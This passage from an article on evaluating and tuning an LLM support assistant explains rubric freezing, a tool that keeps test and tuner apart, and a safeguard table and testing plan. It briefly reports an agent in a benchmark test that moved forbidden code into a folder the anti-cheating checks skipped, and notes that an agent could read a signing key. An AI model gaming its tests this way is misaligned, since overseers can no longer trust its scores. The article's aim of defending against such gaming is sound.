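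Frequent revision is also risky, because an evaluator who has seen the results could add whichever criterion makes its favourite win. MLOps Community's *Agent Evolutions* describes a framework that prevents this by allowing no new scoring criteria once results have come in. The shop can't follow that rule for ever because of criteria drift, but it can keep the rubric fixed during each round of tuning and revise it only between rounds.

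### Keeping the test away from the tuner

Agents and engineers can cheat, so whoever tunes a system shouldn't also control its test. A free tool, autolab-ai's *hills*, separates the two jobs. A coding agent helps write the test, tries to beat its own draft and lists the loopholes it has closed. A person reviews the test and freezes it with a command that the agent may not run. A fresh agent then tunes the system.

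The tuning agent can read the scoring code but not the held-out data. The tool signs every score and ties it to the exact version of the test. Any change to the test starts a new score history, which prevents the mistaken comparison between 84 and 76.

Autolab-ai says that hills prevents people from fooling themselves by accident but doesn't stop a determined person. A determined agent might get round it too, because the signing key is a file outside the agent's working folder, and an agent with access to the user's whole account could presumably read it. In one of *EdgeBench*'s tests, an agent noticed that the checks against cheating skipped a folder, and moved its forbidden code there.

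When a test is frozen, its faults stay in it. Autolab-ai advises users to think hard about the test beforehand and then leave the agent unsupervised for hours or days. If Arize had frozen its link checker and left its agent unsupervised, hills would have signed a perfect score for newsletters that ended in 20 useless links. The separation is still worthwhile, and a small firm can manage it without special software. In the refund shop, the engineer can tune the prompt, the head of customer support can decide the answers and the rubric, and a colleague can keep the final set. However, the engineer then has to wait for someone else to fix a faulty case.

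### A plan for the refund test

| Safeguard | Overfitting | Proxy failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final set, rarely opened | Detects large cases | No help | More than 8 hours of labelling per 100 emails |
| Few looks with little detail | Reduces it | No help | Fewer clues for the tuner |
| The Ladder | Reduces it | No help | Hides most gains below about 5 points on 100 emails |
| Thresholdout | Reduces it | No help | Needs thousands of cases |
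| Rebuilding from a short summary | Detects large cases | No help | Someone has to write a second prompt |
| Fresh cases | Detects and undoes it | Little help | Regular labelling and reruns |
| Sealed audit | Limits false gains | No help | Needs a large hidden set |
| Several unlike graders | Little help | Reduces it, unless they share a bias | More judges to check |
| Second measure, not used for tuning | Little help | Can reveal it | Loses value if used to choose versions |
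| Stopping early | Reduces it | Reduces it | Some real gains go unfound |
| Expert reading | Some help | Detects visible faults | About an hour per 20 replies |
| Revising the rubric | No help | Corrects known faults | Regrading old versions |
| Separate roles | Some help | Prevents tampering, but not honest mistakes in the test | Slower repairs |

The refund shop doesn't need all of these. The following plan would take the head of customer support less than two hours in an average week:

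- After every edit, the engineer runs the 60 optimisation emails and records the score, the emails whose result changed and the average length of the replies.
- Every week, the head of customer support reads 20 random replies to real customers. If she finds a fault that the rubric misses, she notes it for the next revision.
- Every month, she decides the right answers for 35 random new emails before seeing what the assistant did with them. A colleague puts them away unread. The engineer may try two finalists on the 40 held-out emails and learns only whether each one beats the live version by 8 points.
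- Every three months, the colleague runs the original prompt, the live version and the best finalist on the 105 emails collected so far. The shop also checks whether more customers are writing again. Forty of the 105 emails then become the new held-out set. The rest join the optimisation set together with the old held-out emails, and a new collection begins.
- Whenever the policy, the rubric or the model changes, the shop corrects or retires the affected emails, scores the live version again and starts a new score history. The head of customer support also grades a fresh sample of replies to check that the LLM judge still agrees with her.
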